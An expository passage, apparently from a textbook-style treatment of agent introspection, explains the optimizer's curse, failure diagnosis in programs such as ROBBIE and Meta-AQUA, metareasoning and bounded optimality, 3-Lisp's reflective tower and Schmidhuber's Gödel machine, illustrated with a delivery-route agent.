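30 − 5/√π ≈ 27.2 minutes.

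Every trip takes 30 minutes, so the chosen route appears to take 2.8 minutes longer than predicted. Over 400 trips, z is about 14. The result remains significant after correcting for 20 tests, and another 400 trips would show the same gap.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An estimate can be low because the route is fast or because the estimate is wrong, so choosing the lowest one favours both fast routes and underestimates. The rejected estimates average 32.8 minutes, which is too high by the same amount, but the agent never takes those routes, so its traces contain no arrival times that would show this.

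The gap grows with the number of options. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. If the options are equally fast routes and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the gap is 4.2 minutes for three routes and nearly 11 minutes for 40. Real routes share roads and therefore errors, which reduces the gap.

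The curse weakens when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart. For three delivery routes five minutes apart, the average disappointment is 2.7 minutes instead of 1.1.

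A module that mistakes the curse for a faulty formula can make the agent's decisions worse. Suppose it adds 2.8 minutes to every bridge prediction, and roadworks then lengthen the tunnel trip to 32 minutes. The bridge still takes 30 minutes, but its estimates now average 32.8, so the agent will choose the slower tunnel slightly more than half the time.

An engineer can separate the two causes by occasionally sending the van on a randomly chosen route. The curse disappears on those trips because nobody chose the route for its low estimate, but the real bridge bias remains because the queue delays the van regardless of why it took the bridge.

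Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before comparing them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that routes across the city typically take 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the agent's errors have the same standard deviation. If the agent estimates 20 minutes for a route, on average half of the gap between 20 and 30 comes from error, so the agent should move the estimate halfway back, to 25. If these assumptions about the routes are right, the adjusted estimate for the chosen route is correct on average. The agent can also learn the typical time and spread from the routes themselves, an approach known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

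### Finding the responsible step

Once the module finds that the bridge predictions are biased, it has to find the cause. The prediction depends on a distance, a speed and the formula that combines them. If the odometer matches the stored distance, and the van drives at the speed limit everywhere except on the approach to the bridge, the likely cause is that the formula leaves out the queue.

A program can tell a systematic error from bad luck only if it has kept a record of its intermediate steps. Anderson and colleagues describe a dialogue program that interprets requests about trains. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York, and it picks one of the trains at Boston. If the user says no and repeats the request, the original version sends the same train again. The improved version traces the objection to its choice of train and picks a different one.

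ROBBIE, the route planner that Fox and Leake used to study wasted search, uses its assertions about ideal reasoning to locate faults. In *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning*, Fox (1995) explains that each assertion applies to a particular point in the process, such as before, during or after the search for an old plan to adapt. One assertion is that the search will return one plan.

The assertions have to be specific. *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner* criticises an earlier model whose assertions applied to many planners but were too general to identify causes or repairs easily. For the delivery agent, "the chosen route will be the fastest" could fail for dozens of reasons, while a failure of "the stored distance will match the odometer" points to an error in the map. Fox and Leake therefore arranged their assertions in a hierarchy, so that the failure of a general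 one leads to checks of more specific ones.

In Fox's example, a woman driving to a job interview in a new city finds that a street on her route is one-way in the wrong direction. She knew that one-way streets existed but hadn't checked for them when she planned the route. She needs to change which facts she looks up, and learning more about the city wouldn't correct that habit. ROBBIE makes the same kind of repair by adding a feature to the index it uses to search its memory.

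Fox tested ROBBIE on sequences of route problems, comparing a version that only stored new plans with one that also revised its index. The second generally succeeded more often, and its success rate fell more slowly when the problems came in random order. She checked that the differences weren't due to chance by bootstrapping, which resamples the results many times to see how large a difference would arise if the two versions were equally good. Several sequences were anomalous, and in the worst of them introspection made almost no difference.

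### Meta-AQUA's police dog

Cox and Ram's program, Meta-AQUA, reads short computer-generated stories and tries to explain the events in them. It keeps a trace of how it reached each explanation, and it has a library of failure patterns, which are general descriptions of how reasoning goes wrong. When an explanation fails, the program finds a pattern that fits the trace. The pattern provides a possible cause of the failure and a goal for learning.

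In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA starts with the assumption that dogs bark only at animate objects, and it learns from the story that they also bark when they detect contraband. It stores this explanation under dogs that bark at containers. In the next story, a dog barks at a rug with marijuana hidden under it. A rug isn't a container, so the program finds no explanation.

Meta-AQUA could reach this impasse either because it never learned the explanation or because it learned it and filed it in the wrong place. The trace doesn't show which, so to find out, the program generalises the explanation given at the end of the story and starts to store it as if it were new, checking memory for similar explanations. It finds the old one, so the problem was where it had been filed. It then merges the two and files the result under dogs that bark at potential hiding places.

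Cox and Ram evaluated three versions of the program on six sequences totaling 166 stories. For each odd or interesting event, a version scored one point for asking a question about it, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researchers judged the answer correct.

| Version | Average score per sequence |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses failures, sets learning goals and plans the order of repairs | 93.67 |
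| Diagnoses failures and applies the repairs in random order | 76.00 |
| Doesn't learn | 46.67 |

Planning the repairs helped in all six sequences, by 4 to 37 points. In the sequence with the most interactions between repairs, the full version answered 25 questions correctly, compared with 7 for random ordering and 1 for no learning. On one story in that sequence, random ordering scored lower than no learning, because one repair can undo another. For example, if the program deletes weakly supported memories before strengthening the useful ones, it loses some that it should have kept.

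The experiment provides better evidence for planning repairs than for diagnosis. The first two versions make the same diagnoses, so comparing them shows only what learning goals and planning add. Cox and Ram left a test without the diagnosis stage to future research. The program they tested also considered only faults in its knowledge and in how that knowledge was filed. It could not have diagnosed poor goals, flawed reasoning methods or bad input, which are also on their full list of causes.

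Neither ROBBIE nor Meta-AQUA has to deal with much bad luck. ROBBIE treats any departure from its model as a reasoning failure, and Meta-AQUA starts a diagnosis after a single failed explanation. This is reasonable when a story states the true explanation at the end, but a delivery agent that revised its formula after every late parcel would mostly be reacting to traffic accidents. Both systems show that an explicit model of failure can distinguish causes that produce the same symptom, but an engineer would have to add the statistical test before using such a system in a delivery agent.

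### Testing the diagnosis on fresh trips

The trips that suggested a diagnosis are poor evidence for it, because the module picked them out for looking biased. New trips don't have this problem. If the module tests only rain on the next 80 wet trips, it is running one test instead of 20, so the ordinary threshold of 1.96 is enough. If those trips take an average of 0.1 minutes longer than predicted, the module should drop the diagnosis.

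Fresh trips are most useful when rival diagnoses predict different results. The bridge bias of 1.2 minutes could come from a queue or from a map that lists too high a speed limit. A queue would mainly delay rush-hour trips. If those made up a quarter of the 400 trips and the rest ran to time, they would have to run an average of 4.8 minutes over. A wrong speed limit would make trips run over at every hour. The module can compare rush-hour trips with the others over the next few hundred trips.

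Raja and Goel describe a program called STAB that uses this approach to analyse crime reports. A broken window fits both robbery and vandalism, so STAB keeps both hypotheses. It predicts stolen money under the first and no theft under the second, then uses the next report to choose between them. Raja and Goel designed STAB partly to avoid a habit of human analysts, who often settle on one explanation early and then look for evidence that supports it.

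### Bias or preference?

The module can check a predicted arrival time against the actual one, but a choice of route has no such built-in standard. If the agent takes the bridge when the tunnel would be faster, it may have made a mistake, or it may be avoiding the tunnel toll.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on inferring what agents want, uses anchoring to illustrate the problem. Anchoring is the tendency to value something more highly after seeing a large but irrelevant number. Suppose an agent's bid for an object is three-quarters of the object's value to it plus a quarter of a random number it has just seen. If the value is 40 and the number is 80, it bids 50. An observer could conclude that the agent values the object at 40 and is biased, but an unbiased agent that really does value objects more after seeing large numbers would make the same bids.

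In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour. Many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For a delivery agent that always takes the bridge, they include:

- a planner with a faulty formula and a reward for fast delivery;
- a perfect planner and a reward for taking the bridge;
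- a planner that always makes the worst possible choice and a penalty for taking the bridge.

Observing the agent more doesn't help, because all the pairs imply the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because absurd pairs like the last two can be about as simple as any sensible one.

Unlike an outside observer, an introspection module can read the agent's code. In the delivery agent, it would find a variable for predicted duration and an instruction to pick the route with the smallest value. In the anchored agent, it would find one part that calculates a value of 40 and another that mixes in the random number. The code is good evidence of how the agent produces its choices, but it doesn't establish that the first part is the agent's real preference and the second is a bias. That requires a normative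 assumption, which is Armstrong's term for an assumption about what should count as the agent's values.

Armstrong suggests using the agent's model of itself. Suppose the anchored agent, when it plans ahead, expects its future bids to depend only on the object, and stops its future self from seeing the random number whenever it notices the number's effect. We can then reasonably call the effect a bias, because the agent itself works against it. This still assumes that the agent's self-model is the authority on what it values. One reader objected that self-models change, as when a philosopher who uses heroin keeps changing his mind about whether the drug satisfies his real preferences. Armstrong agreed that the distinction may not be definite in principle but thought people could still make good judgements in practice.

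The engineer can usually supply the assumption for a machine built for a purpose. ROBBIE's description of ideal reasoning is such an assumption, written out as assertions. If the delivery company says that only arrival time matters, choosing the slower bridge is an error. If the company also wants to save on tolls, the module needs a figure for how many minutes a toll is worth before it can classify the choice as an error. Underestimating the bridge time is a mistake in either case.

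### Is the fault in the agent or the world?

Even with an agreed standard, an agent can't tell from a failed expectation whether it should change itself or act on the world. Cox (2005) encountered this question in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* when he combined Meta-AQUA with a planner to make an agent called INTRO. INTRO lives in a four-cell corridor with a Wumpus, a monster from a well-known teaching exercise. In this version, the Wumpus is harmless and screams when it is hungry. INTRO identifies the scream as unusual, explains it by hunger, and sets a goal of removing the hunger. The planner then plans to feed the Wumpus, and the screaming stops.

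INTRO could instead have concluded that its idea of normal Wumpus behaviour was wrong, but Cox programmed it always to change the world. He suggested that an agent might choose between the two responses by checking whether a suitable action exists, but noted that it would then have to estimate a plan's chances of success before making it. The single worked example, which he calls contrived, shows that one explanation mechanism can support both responses, but not how to choose between them.

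A good decision procedure can also become a bad one when the world changes. The same 400 bridge trips might have run on time for the first 300 and 4.8 minutes over for the last 100, because roadworks had begun. The overall average is still 1.2 minutes over, but the module should group these trips by date, not by hour.

Anderson, Perlis and their colleagues designed the metacognitive loop for changes of this kind. *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, an essay by Anderson and Perlis, describes its three steps: note that something is amiss, assess it, and guide a response into place. The response can be as simple as asking for help or trying something else, which may help even when the system doesn't know what is wrong. Schmill et al. (2007), in *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems*, present the loop as a complement to earlier work on reflective learning, much of which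 focuses on finding the component responsible for a failure. They wanted a module that would work across many kinds of task.

Anderson and colleagues tested the idea on Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. The learner moves around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. For every square and every possible move, it stores a number Q, its estimate of the reward that the move will eventually lead to. After each move it updates that number:

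Q ← Q + 0.5 × (r + 0.9 × Q′ − Q).

Here r is the reward it has just received and Q′ is the highest number stored for its new square. The learner usually makes the move with the highest Q, but 5 per cent of the time it moves at random, in case it has missed something better.

The learner had 10,000 moves to learn one pair of rewards. Anderson and colleagues then changed the rewards without warning, for instance by swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10. They tried 22 such changes and ran each 20 times. Ordinary Q-learning adapts eventually, but it generally performed worse after larger changes. Adding even simple forms of the loop helped it recover, especially after large changes. After very small changes, it was often better to do little or nothing, and drastic corrections could make performance worse.

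After the swap, the learner soon finds that its old reward has become a penalty, but it has trouble discovering that the old penalty has become a reward. It has learned to avoid that corner, so even when it stands next to the square, it steps there by accident only 1.25 per cent of the time. A loop that reacts to disappointing results is therefore likely to miss the new reward.

The loop is also open to false alarms, since random variation can look like a change in the world. Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when it improves performance:

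D × V > F × I,

where D is the number of real changes it detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average harm each one does.

The same condition can help an engineer choose a threshold for the delivery agent. Suppose the module runs 240 tests a year, and nearly all the suspected biases are imaginary. At a threshold of 1.96, it finds five real biases and raises about 12 false alarms. At 3.02, it finds four real biases and raises less than one false alarm a year. If correcting a real bias saves 100 minutes and a false alarm wastes 20, the lower threshold saves a net 500 − 240 = 260 minutes and the higher one about 388. But if the agent can quickly undo a mistaken correction, so that a false alarm wastes only five minutes, the lower threshold is better, saving 440 minutes against about 397. These totals exclude the computing time the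 tests take.

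## How much inspection is worth its cost, and what inspects the inspector?

Every test for a bias takes computing time that the agent could spend on choosing routes. Whether a test is worth running depends on how likely it is to change what the agent does and how much that change would save. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a formula in their work on metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

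### The value of a computation

They defined the value of a computation as

V = E[value of the best action after it] − value of the best action now − cost.

E is the expected value, an average over the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The agent doesn't know the computation's result in advance, so it finds the action it would choose after each possible result and averages the values of those actions. It then subtracts the value of stopping now and the cost of the computation, including any delay.

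Suppose scoring one route costs one unit, and the delivery company values a minute of the van's time at 100 units. The agent's best route so far takes 23 minutes, and one route is left to score. That route has a 10 per cent chance of taking 20 minutes and otherwise takes longer than 23. Scoring it therefore has a 10 per cent chance of saving 3 minutes, an expected saving of 0.3 minutes, or 30 units. Subtracting the one-unit cost of scoring gives a V of 29, so the route is worth scoring.

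A result that leaves the agent's choice unchanged adds nothing to this average. Liu (1999) summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* and lists two cases in which an agent shouldn't compute: when the time used outweighs the gain, and when the computation can't make a difference.

The old-town search seems to be a case of the latter. Suppose the traces cover 300 parcels, and none of the 32 old-town routes ever won. The chance that one will win next time is then probably below 1 per cent. If a winning route would save three minutes, or 300 units, the expected gain from scoring all 32 is at most 3 units. Scoring them takes 32 units, so V is −29 or worse, and the agent should skip them.

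These calculations use a one-step, or myopic, approximation, which assumes that the agent acts as soon as it finishes the computation in question. In reality, the agent could keep computing, so an exact value would have to account for every sequence of computations that might follow. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes choosing computations optimally as intractable, meaning that it would take an unmanageable amount of computing.

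The approximation fails when computations are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent predicts 20 minutes for the bridge and 23 for the tunnel. It can check traffic on two roads to the tunnel. Each check costs one unit and is equally likely to raise or lower the tunnel prediction by two minutes. After one check, the tunnel prediction is 21 or 25, so the agent takes the bridge either way and V is −1. But both checks together have a one in four chance of lowering the prediction to 19, which would save a minute. The expected gain is 25 units for a cost of 2, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never makes the first check.

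*Learning to Select Computations* presents an algorithm that learns to approximate the best choices. It relies on the true value of the information lying between the one-step value and the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning everything relevant. In the tunnel example, those limits are 0 and 25 units before costs.

A bias in the agent's predictions also distorts V. Suppose the agent predicts 20 minutes for the bridge, which really takes 26, and 23 minutes for the tunnel. A traffic report could lower the tunnel prediction to 21. The agent would calculate that the report is worthless, because it would still choose the bridge, although the tunnel is already the better choice. A module that manages the agent's computations using only the agent's own predictions would therefore leave the bridge bias in place.

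Calculating V also takes time. If estimating whether a route is worth scoring takes two units, the agent would do better to score the route. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Russell and Wefald had a method for doing parts of the calculation in advance. For the delivery agent, this could produce a single rule to skip the old town.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between planning a computation and carrying it out. Suppose the agent has 20 units of time before the van must leave, scoring a route takes one unit, and the eight useful routes are scattered among the 40. If it scores 20 routes at random, it will cover about four of the useful ones. If it first sorts the routes by district, which takes five units, it has 15 left, enough to score all eight. If it does a finer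 sort that takes 15 units, it can score only five.

### Inspecting in batches

An inspection for faults looks like a poor choice if the agent considers only the next parcel. Suppose the inspection costs 2,000 units and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault whose repair would save 3 units per decision. The expected gain on the next parcel is 0.3 units, so an agent that calculated V for that parcel alone would always postpone the inspection.

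But a repair benefits every later decision. If N decisions remain, the inspection pays when

0.1 × 3 × N > 2,000,

which means that N must be more than about 6,700. A van that delivers 100 parcels a day needs 67 more days of service to recover the cost.

Continuous inspection takes far more computation than inspecting decisions in batches. Valitutti and Trautteur's interpreter executes every instruction twice, so it would add at least 40 units to a decision that scores 40 routes, or about 267,000 units over 6,700 decisions. A batch also gives the module enough trips to distinguish a bias from bad luck.

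A clean result makes the next inspection less worthwhile. Suppose the 10 per cent came from a 20 per cent chance that the agent has a fault and a 50 per cent chance that the inspection detects it. If the module finds nothing, the chance that a fault is present falls to 11 per cent, and the chance that a second inspection would find one is 5.6 per cent. The second inspection is worthwhile only if at least 12,000 decisions remain.

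If new faults keep appearing, for example because the city changes its roads, the module needs a schedule. Suppose a new fault appears about once in 50,000 decisions and an inspection finds every fault present. If the module inspects every n decisions, the inspections cost 2,000/n units per decision. A fault lasts for an average of n/2 decisions before the module finds it, so faults cost 3n/100,000 units per decision. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at

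n = √(2,000 × 100,000 / 3) ≈ 8,165.

Each cost is then about 0.245 units per decision, for a total of 0.49. Inspecting every 1,000 decisions would cost about 2.03.

Computing costs least when nobody is waiting for the result, so the timing of an inspection also matters. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* proposes analyzing a system's past problem-solving offline and weighting the analysis by the challenges the system is likely to face. If the delivery agent's module ran at night at a tenth of the cost, the original inspection would break even after about 670 decisions instead of 6,700.

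### A robot that switches detectors

In *Crossing Boundaries* (2012), Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz used a real robot to test whether introspection could save computation. Their design has three levels. Individual components, such as the vision system, monitor themselves and choose between algorithms. A registry watches the computers that run the components and can move a component from a busy machine to an idle one. A goal manager tracks the robot's progress and decides which goals take priority.

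The robot had to drive down a corridor and find the door marked "Research Lab", which was the last of three. All three signs were the same shade of blue. The robot's vision system had two detectors. A colour detector looked for blue patches, which took little computing but couldn't distinguish one sign from another. A feature detector compared details of the image with stored details of the right sign, which was more accurate but much slower.

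In the introspective set-up, the vision system followed four rules:

- Start the feature detector when a request to look for the sign arrives.
- If the feature detector finds nothing for ten seconds, switch to the colour detector.
- If the colour detector finds a possible match, switch back to the feature detector and ask the goal manager to pause the robot.
- If no request arrives for ten seconds, turn off sign detection.

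Krause and colleagues compared this with using either detector alone.

| Set-up | Average processor use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colour detector only | 6.9% | Stopped at the first door, which was wrong |
| Feature detector only | 29.7% | Ignored the wrong doors but drove past the right one |
| Switching between them | 17.7% | Found the right door |

Switching used 40 per cent less of the processor than the feature detector alone. Russell and Wefald's formula explains why the saving didn't harm the task. The colour detector rarely misses the right sign. When it detects nothing, the feature detector would almost certainly detect nothing either, so running the feature detector wouldn't change what the robot does. The robot never calculates this, because its designers built the conclusion into the rules.

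The experiment is weaker evidence that introspection improves performance. Krause and colleagues describe a characteristic run of each set-up in one corridor. The feature detector, used alone, failed because the sign was in view too briefly, and they acknowledge that a slower robot would have avoided this failure but taken longer. The pause was therefore important to the successful run, and a simple rule to stop at every door might have worked too. They also credit introspection with a shorter completion time, but no other set-up completed the task.

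For the first few seconds after each switch back to the feature detector, processor use was slightly higher than when that detector ran alone. The researchers later removed this increase by suspending the detector instead of shutting it down.

### Who checks the schedule?

The robot's designers chose ten seconds by hand, and nothing in the robot checks whether five would be better. The same question applies to the delivery agent's inspection schedule. An engineer could add a second module to inspect the first one's schedule, and a third to inspect the second. Unlike the loop inside a single thread, this regress lets each level finish its work, but there is always another level to add. Adding Minsky's C-brain to watch the B-brain would still leave the question of what inspects the C-brain.

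The simplest answer is to keep the top level fixed and unchecked. The delivery agent's figures show why this often makes sense. Suppose the engineer misjudged how often faults appear and set the inspection interval at twice the best length. The total cost rises from 0.49 units per decision to 0.61. If inspecting the schedule costs 2,000 units and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake of this size, it is worthwhile only if more than 163,000 decisions remain. That is about four and a half years of deliveries, compared with 67 days for the inspection of the agent itself.

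A fixed top level keeps inspection from using too many resources, but it assumes that the engineer's rule is roughly right and stays that way. If a bug prevents the module from running at all, a fault that wastes 3 units per decision could last for the life of the van. A check for gross failures, such as an alarm if the module hasn't reported for 10,000 parcels, is worth having even where fine adjustment isn't.

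### Lipman's hierarchy

A fixed top level looks arbitrary to a theorist because it leaves out decisions the agent could have thought about. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage observed that standard decision theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. He asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox.

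Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, begins with Savage's question: if choosing the best action is too hard, might choosing the best decision procedure be too hard as well? The question applies to some economists' explanation of imperfect choices, which assumed that people use the best procedure, given the effort that thinking takes.

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the rule and can see the number, but doesn't know whether it is prime. A third option is to test the number on a computer. The agent may not know how long the test will take, so it could buy a book of algorithms first. New options bring new uncertainty, which creates further options.

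Lipman asked whether there is a set of options that contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about that same set. Such a set would be a fixed point of the process that adds options. Adding options level by level doesn't generally reach one, because a procedure could perform a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end, and so wouldn't belong to any level.

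His solution is to add another level after all the numbered ones and keep going, numbering the levels with transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond infinity. He proved that this longer sequence always reaches a fixed point if there is a limit, which can be infinitely large, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without a limit, the possible computations would always outnumber the states that are supposed to describe the uncertainty about them. The ordinary sequence of levels is enough if the limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each procedure has a bounded number of steps, all of which are true of a real computer.

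Lipman argues that once the set is complete, one can assume without contradiction that the agent picks the option that seems best to it. One can then consistently describe an agent as both limited and optimal. But he takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. His proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete set, and the person modelling the agent works through the levels, not the agent itself, so an engineer can't use the proof to work out an inspection schedule.

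He also found that no procedure in the complete set can resolve uncertainty about itself, so an agent with every possible method of self-inspection would still be uncertain about the method it was using.

### Choosing the best program from outside

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what the engineer optimises. They compare several standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, but choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. An agent that eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking may be useless. Their example is a chess program that picks the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

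In 1971, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality, a standard that takes into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, the agent must carry out the best sequence of computations for each decision. Finding that sequence is often harder than making the original decision. Simple rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks, have worked well in practice, but there is no reason to suppose that they are optimal.

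Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program. Let M be the machine, E the environment and L the set of programs that M can run. The best program is

l* = the l in L with the highest V(l, M, E),

where V is now the expected value of running program l on that machine in that environment. Russell and Subramanian compare the move from single decisions to programs with the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules.

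The table compares four programs for a delivery agent that will handle 50,000 parcels, using the figures from the earlier examples. All costs are in units per parcel.

| Program | Computing | Missed routes | Faults and inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all 40 routes | 40 | 0 | 1.5 | 41.5 |
| Estimates the value of scoring each route, then scores the best eight | 88 | 3 | 1.5 | 92.5 |
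| Scores only the eight routes outside the old town | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Scores those eight and inspects itself every 8,165 parcels | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The program that reasons about every computation does worst, although it uses the formula for V most carefully. The one with an introspection module does best, because the benefit of removing faults outweighs the resources used by the inspections. The engineer could also enter a program with a second module that inspects the first. This program would win only if the second module saved more resources than it used, so comparing the programs determines how many levels of inspection the agent should have.

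This removes the regress from the agent, but somebody still has to find the program. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who defends bounded optimality as the right goal for agent design, points out that the design problem is itself intractable, so designers will usually be unable to build provably optimal agents. The definition also depends on which problems the agent should expect, and designers have no obvious way to decide which those are. For example, if the city builds a fast road through the old town, the program at the bottom of the table is no longer the best one.

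Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker standard, modelled on how complexity theory compares algorithms, ignoring constant factors in speed. Some programs meet this standard whatever their deadlines, which makes them useful as parts of larger systems. A delivery company is unlikely to have such a proof for its agent, but it can compare a few candidate programs by their total cost.

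### 3-Lisp's endless tower

An engineer may not want to decide in advance how many levels of inspection an agent will need. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), the thesis that introduced the programming language 3-Lisp, puts no limit on the number. An interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another copy runs that interpreter, and so on. A program can inspect and change the state of its own interpreter, then resume running under the changed conditions. Procedures that do this can be inspected in the same way, to any depth. Smith describes the language as an infinite tower but shows that a finite machine can run it.

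Nearly all the levels do nothing unusual. des Rivières (1983), in a draft of *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, numbers the levels from the user's program at level 0. He calls a level "boring" if it processes only the interpreter's own standard code. A program's degree of introspection is the number of the highest level that isn't boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, because level 1 processes the user's code but level 2 processes only the standard interpreter. A program that runs its own code as part of the interpreter at level 1 has degree 2.

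The machine starts with a fixed processor that can run any program of degree 1 directly. If it encounters an instruction that needs a higher degree, it can restart the program with one more copy of the interpreter between the processor and the program. A program of degree n needs n − 1 copies, so this works whenever the degree is finite. It is faster to construct the state the extra interpreter would have reached had it been running from the start, and continue from there.

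Each extra level slows the program down, typically by orders of magnitude, so the machine should also remove levels it no longer needs. This is risky because code at a higher level may have left behind something that takes effect later, which des Rivières compares to a time bomb. Suppose a second-level module relaxes the threshold for the delivery agent's bias tests until roadworks end in March. If the machine removes that level in February, nothing will restore the old threshold.

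3-Lisp therefore makes every level available without running them all, but it doesn't give the agent a way to decide when a higher level is worth the extra computation. It also assumes that the degree of introspection is finite. A program that keeps calling for another level will never finish. The tower also depends on the fixed processor, which no 3-Lisp program can inspect completely. The language's description of itself leaves out error handling, input and output, and memory recycling, so even 3-Lisp has a part that nothing inside the system checks.

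The delivery agent would do well to add levels of inspection only when a fixed rule triggers them. At the stricter threshold for bias tests, the module should raise less than one false alarm a year. If it reports ten biases in a month and none of them show up on fresh trips, the module is probably faulty, and inspecting it becomes worth 2,000 units. Until then, the higher level requires no more than a counter.

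## How can a fault be repaired without breaking the agent?

The safest general method is to repair a copy of the decision procedure and put the copy into service only after it has passed a test. Suppose the module wants to correct the bridge formula. The repair has five steps:

1. Copy the decision procedure.
2. Change the copy, for instance by adding six minutes to every bridge prediction.
3. Test the copy on held-out trips, which are trips that played no part in finding the fault or designing the repair.
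4. Swap the copy in after the agent has finished one decision and before it starts the next.
5. Keep the old version, and go back to it if parcels start to arrive later.

Each step prevents a different kind of damage. If the module edits the live procedure instead of a copy, a parcel may arrive when the edit is only half finished, and a single missing bracket is enough to stop the procedure from running and keep the van in the depot.

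Without held-out trips, the module is likely to adopt repairs that do nothing. Suppose it tries 20 useless repairs on the same 80 trips, and each estimated saving has a standard error of 0.67 minutes. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of the 20 will appear to save about 1.25 minutes a trip, but that saving will disappear on fresh trips. Recorded trips are enough to test the copy's bridge predictions, but the module has to let the copy route some real parcels, picked at random, to test its choices.

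Swapping in a repair in the middle of a decision can mix the old and new versions. Suppose the repair also changes the unit from minutes to seconds, and the swap happens when the agent has scored the bridge but not the tunnel. The agent then compares 20 with 1,380 and takes the bridge. Some systems change themselves as they run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, develops its own software tools as it works. Adding a tool is less risky than altering one, because nothing already under way depends on the new tool.

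Keeping the old version lets the agent reverse a repair that fails in conditions the test didn't cover. If the held-out trips all took place in summer, for example, testing on them won't show that the repaired formula fails when ice closes the bridge. The agent can only return to the old version if the repair hasn't broken the code that restores it, and restoring it doesn't undo the deliveries that went wrong in the meantime.

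### Why the module is harder to repair than the agent

The module may need repair too, for instance if it keeps reporting biases that fresh trips don't confirm. The same five steps apply, but a faulty module can't reliably test its own replacement. If it misreads every arrival time by an hour, it will reject a correct copy because the copy's results differ from its own.

An engineer could instead plant known faults in copies of the agent and count how many the repaired module finds. This takes far more data than testing the agent. Testing for a bias of 1.2 minutes takes about 230 trips, so 50 planted faults of that size would take about 11,500 trips if each were tested on separate trips.

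Recovery is also harder when the module repairs itself. If a repair breaks the agent, parcels arrive late, and the module can detect this and undo the change. But if a repair stops the module from running, only an alarm for missing reports will reveal the failure. The module should therefore be unable to change the code that raises the alarm and restores the old version, which means it can't improve that code either.

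Testing also leaves some risk with each repair. If every repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing irreversible damage, an agent that makes 1,000 repairs has a 63 per cent chance of suffering such damage at least once. Avoiding this accumulated risk is the main attraction of proving in advance that a repair will help.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite pays. It has three main parts:

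- A problem solver deals with the outside world. Any existing learning method will do, and it needn't be a good one.
- A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial software, the cost of each operation, what is known about the environment, and the goal.
- A proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The goal is to maximise a utility u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Because the axioms specify the computational resources that every computation uses, u accounts for those used in searching for proofs. The software can contain a full description of itself without infinite regress for the same reason that a quine can.

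The searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. They can alter a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so they can't introduce an invalid step. One of these instructions turns part of the machine's current memory into a theorem. It first checks that reading that memory won't change it, which avoids the problem a module has when it inspects its own thread.

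After each new line, the machine can check whether it has proved the target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t).

If it has, and time t hasn't passed, the machine waits until t and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace the problem solver, the searcher or both.

The search can be extremely slow because it gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of the time. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the right technique is 20 instructions long and takes 1,000 steps to run. Its share is 1 in 10²⁰, so the search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, such as the 10²⁰ here. The machine might first prove something easier, such as that a small change would double the searcher's speed.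 It could do this without calculating the exact utility with or without the change, since it only has to show which is higher.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that, if the axioms are consistent, switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. His proof is that the machine chooses between switching and continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes every rewrite it might find later. If one of those made waiting the better choice, the machine couldn't have proved the target theorem.

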